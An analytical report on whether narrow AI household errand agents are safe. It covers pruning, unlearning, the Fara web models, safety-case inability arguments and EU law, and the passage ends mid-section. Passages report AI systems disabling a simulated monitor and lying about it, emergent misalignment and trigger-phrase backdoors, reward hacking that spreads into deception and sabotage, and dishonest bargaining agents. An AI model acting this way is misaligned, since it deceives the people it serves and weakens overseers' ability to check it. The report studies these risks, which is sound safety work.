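In one experiment, researchers trained small neural networks on an artificial task in which a hard skill consists of several easy ones. Each example is a row of 68 digits, each 0 or 1. The first four are switches, and each switch belongs to a hidden group of four among the other 64 digits. If only one switch is on, the network must say whether the number of 1s in that switch's group is odd or even. If all four are on, it must say whether the number of 1s among all 16 digits in the four groups is odd or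 even. The network isn't told which digits are in which group, so it has to learn this from the correct answers.

Suppose the four groups contain three, two, one and one 1s, for a total of seven, which is odd. A network that can already classify each group as odd or even has a shortcut. The groups are odd, even, odd and odd, and because the number of odd groups, three, is itself odd, the total is odd.

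Without the shortcut, the task is very hard. A learner that sees only the hard version has to find all 16 digits at once, and there are about 489 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four, and a learner that knows the four groups has only four answers to combine.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the four easy skills and the hard one. Of these, 27 learned the hard skill within two billion examples, usually within the first 200 million. The researchers trained another 40 networks on the hard skill alone, and none learned it within two billion examples. Only a fifth of the examples in the mix were of the hard skill, so the networks that learned it saw far fewer examples of it than those trained on it alone.

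A comparison of network structures supports this explanation. A network with two hidden layers can evaluate the groups in the first layer and combine the results in the second. These networks learned much faster than those with one hidden layer, and more of them succeeded (27 compared with 19).

Errands also seem to have nested skills. Answering the circus camp's offer requires reading an email, comparing dates and judging what a child would want, and a model that practised only on finished errands would have to learn all of these at once. But the "broad" training in the experiment contained only the parts of the hard skill. The result is therefore a reason to train a household model on the parts of errands as well as on whole ones, but it doesn't show that the model needs unrelated knowledge such as Roman history.

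A fixed step has few parts, but an open-ended one may include a lot of what people know about ordinary life, such as how long someone takes to recover from a hip operation. A company that tried to supply all of those parts could end up with training data almost as varied as a general-purpose model's.

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it isn't clear whether real tasks show such strong effects. They also point out that in many fields, developers can train a narrow model on data from that field alone. Their example is self-driving cars, which don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

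Self-driving cars show that some difficult real-world jobs don't need general training. They are weaker evidence that a narrow model could do household errands, because a car has to deal only with roads and the things on them, while a household agent gets its errands in ordinary language and they can involve anything in a family's life.

### Cutting a general model down

A company could instead start with a general model and remove the skills that errands don't need. One method is pruning, or deleting parts of a network and then training the rest a little more to repair the damage. Removing a skill this way would be easy if each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network.

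Michaud and colleagues found that skills often overlapped. They taught networks two separate families of odd-or-even skills, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. Even when they deleted as many as they could without losing that family, a little training often revived part of the other. The result varied with the network's random starting point, and some networks lost the unwanted skill permanently.

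They also found a remedy that worked in these small networks. Before pruning, they trained the network further on the skill they wanted, with a penalty that pushed whole groups of connections towards zero. They could then prune more, and could not revive the unwanted skill at all.

In a real language model, the overlap looked at least as great. Michaud and colleagues narrowed Llama-3.2-1B, a billion-parameter model, to predicting Python code. After some further training, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant, so their method didn't find a separate "Python part" to keep. Errands would probably be even harder to isolate, since they depend on everyday language that the model also uses for nearly everything else.

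Michaud and colleagues didn't test what the smaller model could still do outside Python, so the experiment shows only that pruning can save computing power. They acknowledge that their way of choosing what to delete was simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly. How well that works may depend on what general ability consists of. If a general model is largely a collection of separate skills, a developer should in principle be able to transfer the few that errands need. If it instead relies mostly on one unified method, the researchers suggest, it could be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one.

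Distillation trains a new, smaller model to imitate the probabilities that a large model, called the teacher, gives to each possible answer. If the text so far is "Theo can't eat", the teacher might give "nuts" 50% and "eggs" 30%, which is more informative than a single correct word. The new model learns only what its training examples cover, so distillation suits someone who wants a narrow model. But in the Python experiment, cutting down an existing model took less data than distilling one from scratch, so a company that cares mainly about cost will tend to start with a general model.

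Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge without making the model smaller. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested how well this survives compression. Developers often compress a model before release by rounding each of its numbers to one of 16 values, which makes it cheaper to run. Most unlearning methods spread their changes over billions of numbers, so each number changes by only about a millionth. The gap between neighbouring rounded values is around 840 times that, so rounding cancels most of the changes.

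The test used questions about hazardous biology. Methods that had removed a meaningful amount of knowledge lost part of that effect after compression. Methods whose effect survived compression had usually changed the model very little, lowering its accuracy on those questions by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Sadhu and colleagues propose a method that finds the parts of the model that produce the unwanted answers, then makes each change there large enough to survive the rounding done in compression. With this method, compression reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further four points, while the score on a general knowledge test stayed within three points of the original model's.

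This is promising for removing a known topic, and it matters for household agents because a model that runs on a family's own computer is a likely candidate for compression. But unlearning needs a list of what to forget, and nobody has written the list for an errands model, which would cover nearly everything except errands. The model would also have to keep some skills that have many other uses. For instance, an agent that bargains over a coat has to be able to persuade strangers.

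### Small agents for the web

Microsoft's Fara models may be the closest to a working errands model. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes one with seven billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. It takes screenshots as input and outputs clicks, scrolling and typing.

No large collection of recorded web errands existed to train the model on, so the researchers built a system to produce one. Software used real web pages to propose tasks such as booking two cinema tickets. A team of AI agents attempted the tasks, and other models checked the results. This produced about 145,000 successful runs at roughly $1 each. The table shows how often the agents succeeded at several kinds of household task.

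| Task | Successful attempts | Average actions when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping for one item | 9% | 10 |
| Reserving or ordering at a restaurant | 31% | 23 |
| Finding a hotel | 13% | 28 |
| Comparing prices | 33% | 32 |
| Shopping for three to seven items | 21% | 51 |

These scores are for the agents that produced the training data, not for Fara-7B. They also partly reflect websites blocking bots. Success at shopping for one item rose from 9% to 35% with a browser service that reduces blocking. The agents also got stuck repeating themselves more often on longer errands, in up to 25% of completed runs with shopping lists, compared with 7.5% of those with a single item.

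Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-7B to stop before using personal details in a transaction, writing to someone on the user's behalf or doing anything hard to reverse. The runs it was trained on also ended at those points, so the model had no examples of what to do next. On registration morning it could find the right camp, but it might not behave as expected once a parent told it to book.

Its successor, a 2026 family of models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, addresses this. In *Fara1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues describe building working imitations of sites that need a login, including email, a calendar and a marketplace, so that the models could practise sending and booking without affecting anyone. The models learned to copy successful runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

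The table compares the models on two sets of tasks on live websites. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites, and WebTailBench covers less common kinds of task.

| Model | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 58.3% | not given |
| Fara1.5, 9 billion parameters | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| Fara1.5, 27 billion parameters | 72.3% | not given |
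| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 57.4% |

A companion announcement, Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, reports that the largest model scores more than 90% on Online-Mind2Web. The 72.3% figure is safer to use because it is an average of three runs from a detailed comparison.

On popular sites, the small models beat some well-known large systems and came fairly close to their teacher. On less common tasks, the nine-billion-parameter model finished little more than half as many as GPT-5.4. It came closer to GPT-5.4 on the intermediate steps, scoring 64.5% against 79.6%, so it often did much of a task correctly without finishing it. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

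The pattern is similar on the practice sites. The same Fara1.5 model completed 77% of new email tasks and 68% of new scheduling tasks, compared with 82% and 76% for its teacher. On Stay, apparently an imitation of an accommodation booking site, it completed 56% and its teacher 75%. These scores somewhat overstate the small model's ability, because it had trained on the same imitation sites. Fara-7B, which had not trained on them, averaged 19% across all six. But Fara-7B was also an older model, so the lack of practice may not explain the whole gap.

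### Why a small model may not be narrow

The Fara models are small but less clearly narrow, since small size and narrowness don't always go together. The program that finds the best set of coupons is both small and narrow. Drexler's ideal translator would do one job but could be enormous.

Awadallah and colleagues built Fara1.5 on Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model, and chose training data that would keep or improve some of its other skills, such as answering questions about images. One of their comparisons suggests how much the general model contributed. After a small amount of training on other sites, the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 completed 73% of tasks on four live websites, one of them a recipe site. Practice on imitations of those four sites raised this to 83%, and the finished Fara1.5 reached 90%. The specialised training therefore improved a model that could already do most of the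 tasks.

A web browser also gives access to many different tasks, including banking, applying for work and writing to strangers. Microsoft's *Fara1.5 4B*, the page for the smallest model, has users start the model with an instruction describing it as "specialized for web browsers". The same page warns against giving the model unrestricted browser access on a computer that holds anything sensitive, a warning that would be unnecessary for a program that could only reserve tables.

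Microsoft has also tried to make the coordinator small. MagenticBrain, with 14 billion parameters, turns a vague request into a plan, chooses a tool for each step, writes code when that is quicker, and hands browser work to Fara1.5. According to Microsoft Research, the project is a bet that such work depends on using tools well, not on knowledge alone. The harness plans one step at a time and shortens the record of earlier steps, because small models perform worse as the text they must process gets longer. Demonstrations include booking a restaurant and finding prices for the ingredients in a recipe.

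This resembles Drexler's arrangement of specialists and a coordinator, and it shows that the coordinator needn't be one of the largest models. But MagenticBrain began as Qwen 3, another general-purpose model, and an agent that writes its own programs can do jobs that nobody listed. The announcement gives no test scores for MagenticBrain, so it's hard to say how well it would handle the grandmother's email.

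The Fara project also fits Drexler's distinction between developing a system and using it. A large general model did much of the development work in the laboratory, and the family uses a smaller one. But a model trained only to copy its teacher's successful runs is unlikely to do better than the teacher.

### Steps covered and what they cost

Narrow services could cover the 16 fixed and specialist steps in the three errands. They could cover three more if the family accepted simple rules in place of judgement. The family could take a refund for every missing grocery item, sell clothes only at a fixed price and let any dissatisfied buyer return the goods. This table counts those three steps separately.

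| Errand | Steps | Narrow services | A simple rule instead of judgement | Left to a parent or a general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week of meals | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Holiday camps | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Outgrown clothes | 11 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 32 | 16 | 3 | 13 |

Many families would lose little by following the rules. The fixed price in the earlier example left the family less than £4 short of what a perfect bargainer could have earned, though always taking refunds means that some dinners will lack an ingredient. The larger burdens are the time the parent spends on the other 13 steps and the work of keeping each service connected to shops and camps that change their websites.

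A small web model like Fara1.5 mainly saves the work of writing a connection for each site. It can compare shops, search for camps and fill in a listing on sites that have no connection, and Fara-7B cost a few cents per task on average. But it is less likely than a large model to succeed on unusual sites, and less reliable on fixed steps than ordinary code, which almost always works. Narrow services could already do most of the steps it covers. It can stop and ask when a form needs a fact it lacks, but its published tests don't show whether it would notice that the family needs childcare in August.

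Adding a coordinator such as MagenticBrain would let software attempt the other 13 steps too. The family would then be relying on a general-purpose model again, but a smaller one that can run on their own computer.

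## Whether the case that narrow assistants are safe survives

If whole errands need a general-purpose model, that poses a problem for the popular argument that narrow AI systems are the safe kind to build.

### The argument and the people behind it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a New York Times essay in October 2025 that the technology industry should stop focusing so heavily on all-purpose tools and build "narrow, specialized A.I. tools engineered for particular problems" (quoted in his *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*). One of his reasons was that narrow tools often work better (*Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential*, the 2025 reprint in The Straits Times).

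Another reason was safety. Goforth's *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* quotes Marcus on studies in which generative AI deceived its operators or tried blackmail. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and Waymo's driving software "won't misbehave that way because their operating parameters are much narrower".

In the *Executive summary* of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre instead locates the danger in systems that combine three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Systems that are strong in only one worry him least. His examples, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but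 also riskier, and he expects managing them to take major effort.

Neither writer claims that every narrow system is safe, and neither is mainly concerned with household assistants. Marcus wanted specialised tools for science, medicine, technology and education. Aguirre writes that calling an AI a tool means only that it isn't inherently unsafe, and compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. But a company with a family assistant to sell could easily turn their reasoning into this argument:

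1. A system without broad ability can't do grave harm.
2. Household assistants need no broad ability.
3. So household assistants are safe.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. An assistant may have broad ability without needing it, just as someone who washes dishes for a living may have a degree in chemistry. The argument also needs the premise that an assistant has no more ability than its errands require.

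The meaning of "grave" also matters. Researchers who write about AI catastrophes usually mean something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. An assistant could be safe by that standard and still leave a child waiting at school.

### What a seller would have to prove

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) notes that aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing relied on safety cases long before AI developers did. The claim that narrow assistants are safe is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a system is safe because it can't do serious harm.

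*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, illustrates four types of safety argument with reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security company may say that the diamond is secure (deference to an expert).

An inability argument has to hold even if someone publishes the model and removes every restriction. A company that says its assistant can't submit a form without approval is describing the jail, not the infant. To make an inability argument for an agent that books camps, the company would have to show six things:

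1. Its testers have listed the ways in which the model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe. One is that the model earns money online, copies itself and keeps growing.
2. The testers have designed safe substitutes, called proxy tasks, such that a model that fails them can't carry out the dangerous plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after further training on examples of people doing them.
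4. That training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The testers are about as good at thinking of dangerous plans as criminals, or the model itself, would be.

For the plan in the first step, Clymer and colleagues suggest a proxy task in which the model uses a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A camp-booking agent may have to do almost the same thing, since Toronto parents need an online account before they can register. A good household agent would therefore probably pass this test, and the inability argument holds only if the model fails it.

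Passing the account-opening test wouldn't show that the agent is dangerous, because it might still be unable to do the rest of what building an online business requires. But the test can rule out that ability only in models that fail it, so the company would have to replace it with a harder one, such as whether the model can earn more than it costs to run.

The third step is a problem for companies that narrow a general model by further training. A school-forms model may refuse to write a phishing email, or write a bad one, but recover the skill after training on a few hundred examples. Skills often partly returned in this way in the pruning experiments by Michaud and colleagues.

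Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong but give them the lowest mark for scalability. They expect these arguments to fail before AI can automate half of the mental work, by economic value, in any of the ten largest economies. They also recommend that a separate group of experts present regulators with a "risk case" against the system. A buyer who has only the seller's reasons for calling an assistant narrow lacks that opposing case.

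### Whether errands need broad ability

The second premise is true of an assistant that does part of an errand. Narrow services and simple rules could cover 19 of the 32 steps in the three errands, and a parent who does the rest can have a useful assistant with no broad ability.

The premise is much harder to defend for an assistant that does the whole errand. Someone or something still has to recognize that a grandmother's hip operation affects childcare in August. Even handling the permission slips required most of the abilities in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, though only at a low level.

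Marcus uses Waymo as an example of a narrow system, but Aguirre calls driving only "nominally" narrow. Aguirre writes that a fairly small system can drive fairly reliably, but driving as reliably as safety demands takes extensive knowledge of the real world. Something similar may be true of errands. A narrow program can plan dinners for most weeks, but it may take broad knowledge to handle a week when something unusual happens.

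A seller can keep the second premise by promising less, for example a service that only finds camps and fits the weeks together, leaving everything else to the parent. But that conflicts with also promising that the parent won't have to think about camps.

### Whether narrow systems can do grave harm

The first premise is false as stated. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wants a new biological weapon needs only a model that is very good at biology. It compares such a model to a toddler with a gun.

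The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, made it design more toxic ones. The report also cites a study of the best-performing biological AI tools, which found that 23% had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

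Some of these tools are less narrow than they sound. Bengio and colleagues count a model as general-purpose if it can predict the structures of many classes of biological molecule, because people can adapt it to a variety of tasks. They count AlphaFold 3 as one such model, whereas Marcus gives AlphaFold as an example of a narrow system. The toxicity tool is a clearer counterexample to the claim that narrow tools are safe, since it did one job and became dangerous when someone reversed its goal.

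Even so, such a tool can't plan an attack, buy the ingredients or hide the work. A capable person has to do those things. Transformer's article also says that some risks, including loss of control, do depend on general AI. So it's still reasonable to hold the weaker premise that a system with one narrow ability can't do grave harm by itself, and that if the ability is harmless, the system gives little help to anyone who wants to do harm.

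A program that combines grocery coupons easily meets that condition. An agent that bargains over clothes is a harder case, because if it can persuade a stranger to pay £46 for a coat, it could use the same skill to sell a coat that doesn't exist. One person with such an agent could hold thousands of conversations at once. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI for scams and fraud, although nobody has good data on how often.

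Harm could also come from many small mistakes made at the same time. Agents that share a model may share its faults, and more than 10 million people had set up Muse within six weeks of its launch. If a fault made one in a thousand of those agents place a single wrong order for $200, roughly the average purchase, the orders would total $2 million. The total would reach $1 billion only if half of the agents made the same mistake, and many of the buyers could get a refund. Wrong purchases are therefore unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even with a very popular agent.

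### General but too weak

A seller could concede that household assistants are general but argue that they are not capable enough to do grave harm. This is a better argument than claiming they are narrow, because it fits the systems people use.

The case that narrow assistants are safe has some expert support. In a February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the abilities to escape human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, repeats the judgement and adds that evidence of the relevant abilities is growing. The February report covers evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. The models that now do best at errands are far stronger than those agents. The Singapore document also recommends continuous monitoring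 of systems such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with leading skill at cyberattacks.

The "too weak" argument depends on the model's capability, not on household use. If an assistant is safe because its model is weak, the same model is just as safe in an office, and using a stronger model to plan dinners does not make it safer. A buyer would need to know which model the product uses and which tests it failed.

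The demand for useful assistants also makes it harder to keep them weak. Even the best agents fail more than a third of everyday requests. A parent who is unhappy with that will want a better agent, and so far the agents that are better at errands have also been better at other things. Parents have some choice, since GPT-6.1 Sol does errands nearly as well as the more expensive GPT-6 Astra, but Sol is not a weak model either.

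The argument that narrow assistants are safe is strongest for small models such as Fara1.5 and MagenticBrain. They can do useful parts of an errand, and their size makes them less likely to be able to plan a serious attack. But families would download them to their own computers, where the maker can't monitor them. Anyone could then train a copy further, so the tests would have to measure what the model can do after somebody has tried hard to improve it.

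An inability argument can also stop being valid without the family noticing. Gemini Spark first ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash (Willison, 2026). In October, Google began offering the newer Gemini 4 Argon in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, the harness behind Spark, according to Li's *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). That doesn't establish which model now runs the errands, but it shows how easily a maker can change the model behind a product without changing its name or buttons. After such a change, an argument about what the old model couldn't do would need new tests.

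### Which dangerous abilities errands call for

The "too weak" argument would be more convincing if errands required different abilities from the ones that worry safety researchers, because a developer could then improve the former without improving the latter.

Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that could help an AI system escape human control. They treat cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as separate risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds three abilities to the loss-of-control list: getting money and computing power, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing AI research. The table combines these and compares them with the three errands. The last two columns are this report's own judgement.

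| Ability linked to serious harm | Where an errand calls for it | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing long plans despite obstacles | Keeping a summer of camps on track from January to August | Yes |
| Inferring what people believe and want | Working out what "I don't mind" means | Yes |
| Persuasion | Bargaining over a coat | Yes, unless the price is fixed |
| Earning or seizing money and computing power | Paying for groceries, selling clothes | Partly |
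| Knowing about itself and its situation | Knowing what it may do and which facts it lacks | Partly |
| Attacking computer systems | Writing short programs for sums and checks | Partly |
| Deception | Nowhere | No |
| Evading oversight | Nowhere | No |
| Copying itself and adapting | Nowhere | No |
| AI research | Nowhere | No |
| Designing biological or chemical weapons | Nowhere | No |

The abilities that clearly contribute to both errands and loss of control are those that help with almost any goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls agency "crucial" to loss of control because it lets a system operate independently and possibly drift from its original purpose. The review also describes persuasion as a generally useful skill, and it is useful for errands such as selling a coat. A developer can't remove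 agency or persuasion without making the agent worse at errands.

A household agent has to be persistent in the sense that it keeps working on a plan for months and tries another route when a website fails. Bengio and colleagues use "persistence" to mean that a system keeps running even when people try to shut it down. None of the three errands requires this second kind, and an agent that a parent can't switch off would be a worse product.

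Handling money overlaps only partly, because paying for a camp with a parent's card is different from building up funds of one's own, even if both involve the same checkout page. Selling clothes is a little closer, since the agent finds buyers, agrees prices and brings in money. The remaining difference is mostly who gets the £45 and whether the agent could decide to keep it.

Code is similar. An agent can use a ten-line program to add up a shopping list and another to check a family's table of camp weeks for gaps. Finding unknown weaknesses in other people's software takes much more skill. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the weaknesses in real software. A specialised errands model could do without that skill, but a general-purpose model that writes good programs probably has some of it.

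Bargaining doesn't require deception either. A seller can keep their lowest acceptable price private without creating a false belief, which inventing another buyer would do. The agent in Anthropic's office market that made up a house move did something its errand didn't require.

Evading oversight is the entry most likely to change. Many websites try to block agents, and an agent that gets past the blocks will finish more errands. A company that rewards its agent for finished bookings could therefore reward it for looking human or solving puzzles meant to stop it. This is still very different from disabling a safety monitor, but a careful developer would avoid training an agent to treat other people's checks as obstacles.

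The table gives some support to people who want safer household agents. In principle, a developer could build one that knows nothing about viruses and can't break into a computer. The table doesn't describe the agents that families have now, because developers didn't build those from a list of the capabilities errands require.

### What the models in household products can do

Most of the big companies in this market also develop leading general-purpose models. Personal notes by dsebastien list six always-on agents that appeared between May and October 2026: Google's Gemini Spark (renamed Task in October), Grok Bot, Meta's Muse, Microsoft Autopilot, OpenAI's Dots and Claude Duet. None of these companies seems to have started by asking how little capability a household agent needs.

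Such agents have at least two of the three properties Aguirre considers dangerous. They are autonomous, within limits, and general enough to take on many kinds of job. An agent that runs on a model like GPT-6 Astra also has a good deal of the third, intelligence. Aguirre notes that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He does want people to have loyal AI assistants, but with abilities limited to suit the use and the risk.

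Developers' safety reports show how far a model's abilities can exceed what an errand requires. In 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, its label for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Bengio and colleagues explain that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached this level and switched on extra safeguards as a precaution.

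ChatGPT's agent also planned Maurer's week of meals, which required no knowledge of viruses. Yet an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, and models of this kind still have such knowledge when they are used for errands like comparing pasta prices.

The other developers reached similar points in the same year. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model because it couldn't rule out that further tests would show dangerous knowledge of weapons. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model in the same line, was the stronger bargainer in Anthropic's office market. At Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. That warning doesn't apply directly to Spark, which started on a different and faster model, but it shows that Google's general-purpose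 models were approaching this kind of risk more than a year ago.

These reports mark a change in how developers argue that their systems are safe. In 2024 they relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a typical example, in which a developer lists dangerous abilities and gives evidence that the system lacks each one. By the following year, developers could no longer say with confidence that their systems lacked dangerous abilities in biology, so they added filters that block dangerous questions and answers.

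When a model's maker has conceded that the model may have a dangerous ability, it is hard for a company that builds a household product on it to argue that the product is safe because it lacks that ability. The concession applies even if the company advertises the product for school lunches. The product may still be safe, for example because the filters work or because limits on its permissions stop it from acting, but then the argument for its safety has to rest on those protections.

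A family agent built on a general model may inherit the model's behavior as well as its knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory test in which models had a goal to achieve "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about it. In another case, an AI playing a game explained its silence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. These behaviors did not come from training on errands.

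### Narrow training can change more than one skill

A company that trains a general model further on errands to get rid of such habits may also change how the model behaves everywhere else. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on one narrow job can have this effect.

Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of a programming assistant's responses. In each example, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or people. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming.

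On a selected set of these questions, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and when a user complained of boredom, it recommended trying old medicines from the cabinet.

When the same kind of training used secure code, the model's behaviour elsewhere didn't deteriorate. It also stayed normal when the code had the same flaws but the user had asked for them for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the deterioration. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping.

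In another experiment, the training examples contained flawed code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model behaved badly when the phrase was present and looked normal otherwise. A company that tested such a model without knowing the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Later research suggested that the effect was both more common and more treatable than it had first appeared. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, so choosing a small model doesn't prevent it. OpenAI researchers traced the effect in GPT-4o to a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona", and found that a few hundred good examples could largely restore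 normal behaviour.

Anthropic researchers found a version of the effect that occurs without deliberately bad examples. They gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive and to sabotage unrelated work. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the increase in deception and sabotage.

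Household agents could meet the same conditions. Companies train them on imitation shops and calendars, where a program checks whether the agent has finished the task. If an agent can get credit for a booking by making the confirmation page appear without paying, it may learn to do so. Training an agent to haggle is another possible route, since *Used Car Salesbots?* found that agents trained to get better deals became less honest. Someone should test whether that dishonesty would spread from selling coats to reporting the family's spending.

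These results don't show that training on errands is usually harmful. Most errands are honest work, and the comparison with secure code suggests that ordinary specialised training doesn't change a model's character. But the results do undermine the common reassurance that training a model for a narrow job changes only how it does that job. A company that has trained a model to sell clothes also needs to test how it behaves on tasks other than selling.

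### How European law divides narrow from general

The European Union's AI Act uses both ideas, for different purposes. The phrase "narrow procedural task" appears in the rules on high-risk systems, which normally impose strict duties on AI systems used in sensitive areas the Act lists, such as hiring, school admissions and credit. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because its maker intends it only for a narrow procedural task. The Act's examples of such tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents and spotting duplicate applications. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

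A service that reads camp websites into a table does almost exactly what the first example describes. But it doesn't need the exception, because meals, holiday camps and second-hand coats aren't on the list of sensitive areas. An agent that fills in a benefits form for a parent probably isn't on the list either, because the list is aimed at the systems authorities use to decide such claims. If a household agent fell within a sensitive area, its record of a family's tastes and habits might well count as profiling, which would disqualify the agent from the exception.

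The rules for general-purpose AI models are based on ability instead. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so calling it a family assistant does not exempt it. Its developer still has to document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright.

As a rough test, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines normally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A model that passes this threshold but can only transcribe speech doesn't count, because its range of tasks is too narrow. At 10²⁵ operations, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report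 serious incidents.

MagenticBrain, Microsoft's small coordinator, shows where a household model might fall. It began as a version of Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters, and Qwen 3's developers trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A standard estimate multiplies parameters by tokens by six:

6 × 14 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 30 times the guideline for a general-purpose model and a third of the level for systemic risk. So under the Act, a model small enough for a home computer can be general without being among the most dangerous.

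Under the same guidelines, a company that further trains such a model takes on the duties of a model developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. For this model, that would mean training on roughly 12 trillion more tokens, far more than a firm would use by adding ten thousand school forms. The original developer would remain responsible for the model. The firm would be responsible for its product, and would have to make sure that a stranger asking about the coat can tell that an AI is answering.

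Most of the families these rules protect do not yet have access to Google's agent. dsebastien's notes, which cover the October name change, still list it as unavailable in the European Economic Area.

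## Whether limits on authority can replace limits on ability

Even if a company can't show that its model lacks dangerous abilities, it can still limit what a household agent has permission to do. A family does something similar when it leaves a babysitter £20 for pizza and keeps the bank card, instead of looking for a sitter who is unable to steal.

### Capability and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the general case for limiting authority instead of ability. They separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. The usual worry about advanced AI is that growing capability brings growing power, and that power leads to loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep growing, but they would concentrate on keeping capable systems from gaining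 much power rather than on training powerful systems to behave well.

They also think that people rely too much on the most obvious limit, in which a person approves everything the AI does. In most settings, they argue, this removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the person becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe product wins. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere, several of which have household versions:

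- "Least privilege" means giving a program access only to what its job requires. CC's separate Google account is an example.
- A circuit breaker stops everything when some measure passes a threshold. A spending cap is a simple one.
- Reversible actions leave time to notice a mistake. An agent can move emails to a folder instead of deleting them, or hold an order for an hour before sending it.
- Monitoring brings in a person only when something looks wrong. Sentinel, the agent that checks Muse, is partly a monitor.

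Card companies have begun to sell limits on an agent's authority. Flagship Advisory Partners (2026), a consultancy, describes an American Express service that lets people have an agent make purchases without exposing the card number.

A spending cap takes some planning. Suppose the Toronto family gives its agent a card with a limit of $250 a week, enough for groceries. On 31 March the agent has to pay for 16 weeks of camp, which costs $1,646.40, or $823.20 if the family pays half up front. The bank would decline the payment at 7:01 a.m. The parents could raise the limit to $850 for that morning and allow payments only to the city. But no cap protects against actions that spend no money, such as deleting an email.

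### Three settings for one purchase

People differ in how much they want to hand over. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, tested whether agents can adapt to this. In one of their ten simulated scenarios, Jordan asks about a £150 computer monitor, and the agent has to work out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable. Later the shop delivers the wrong cable, and the monitor's price drops to £135, which entitles Jordan to a £15 refund. The agent deals with one of three versions of Jordan:

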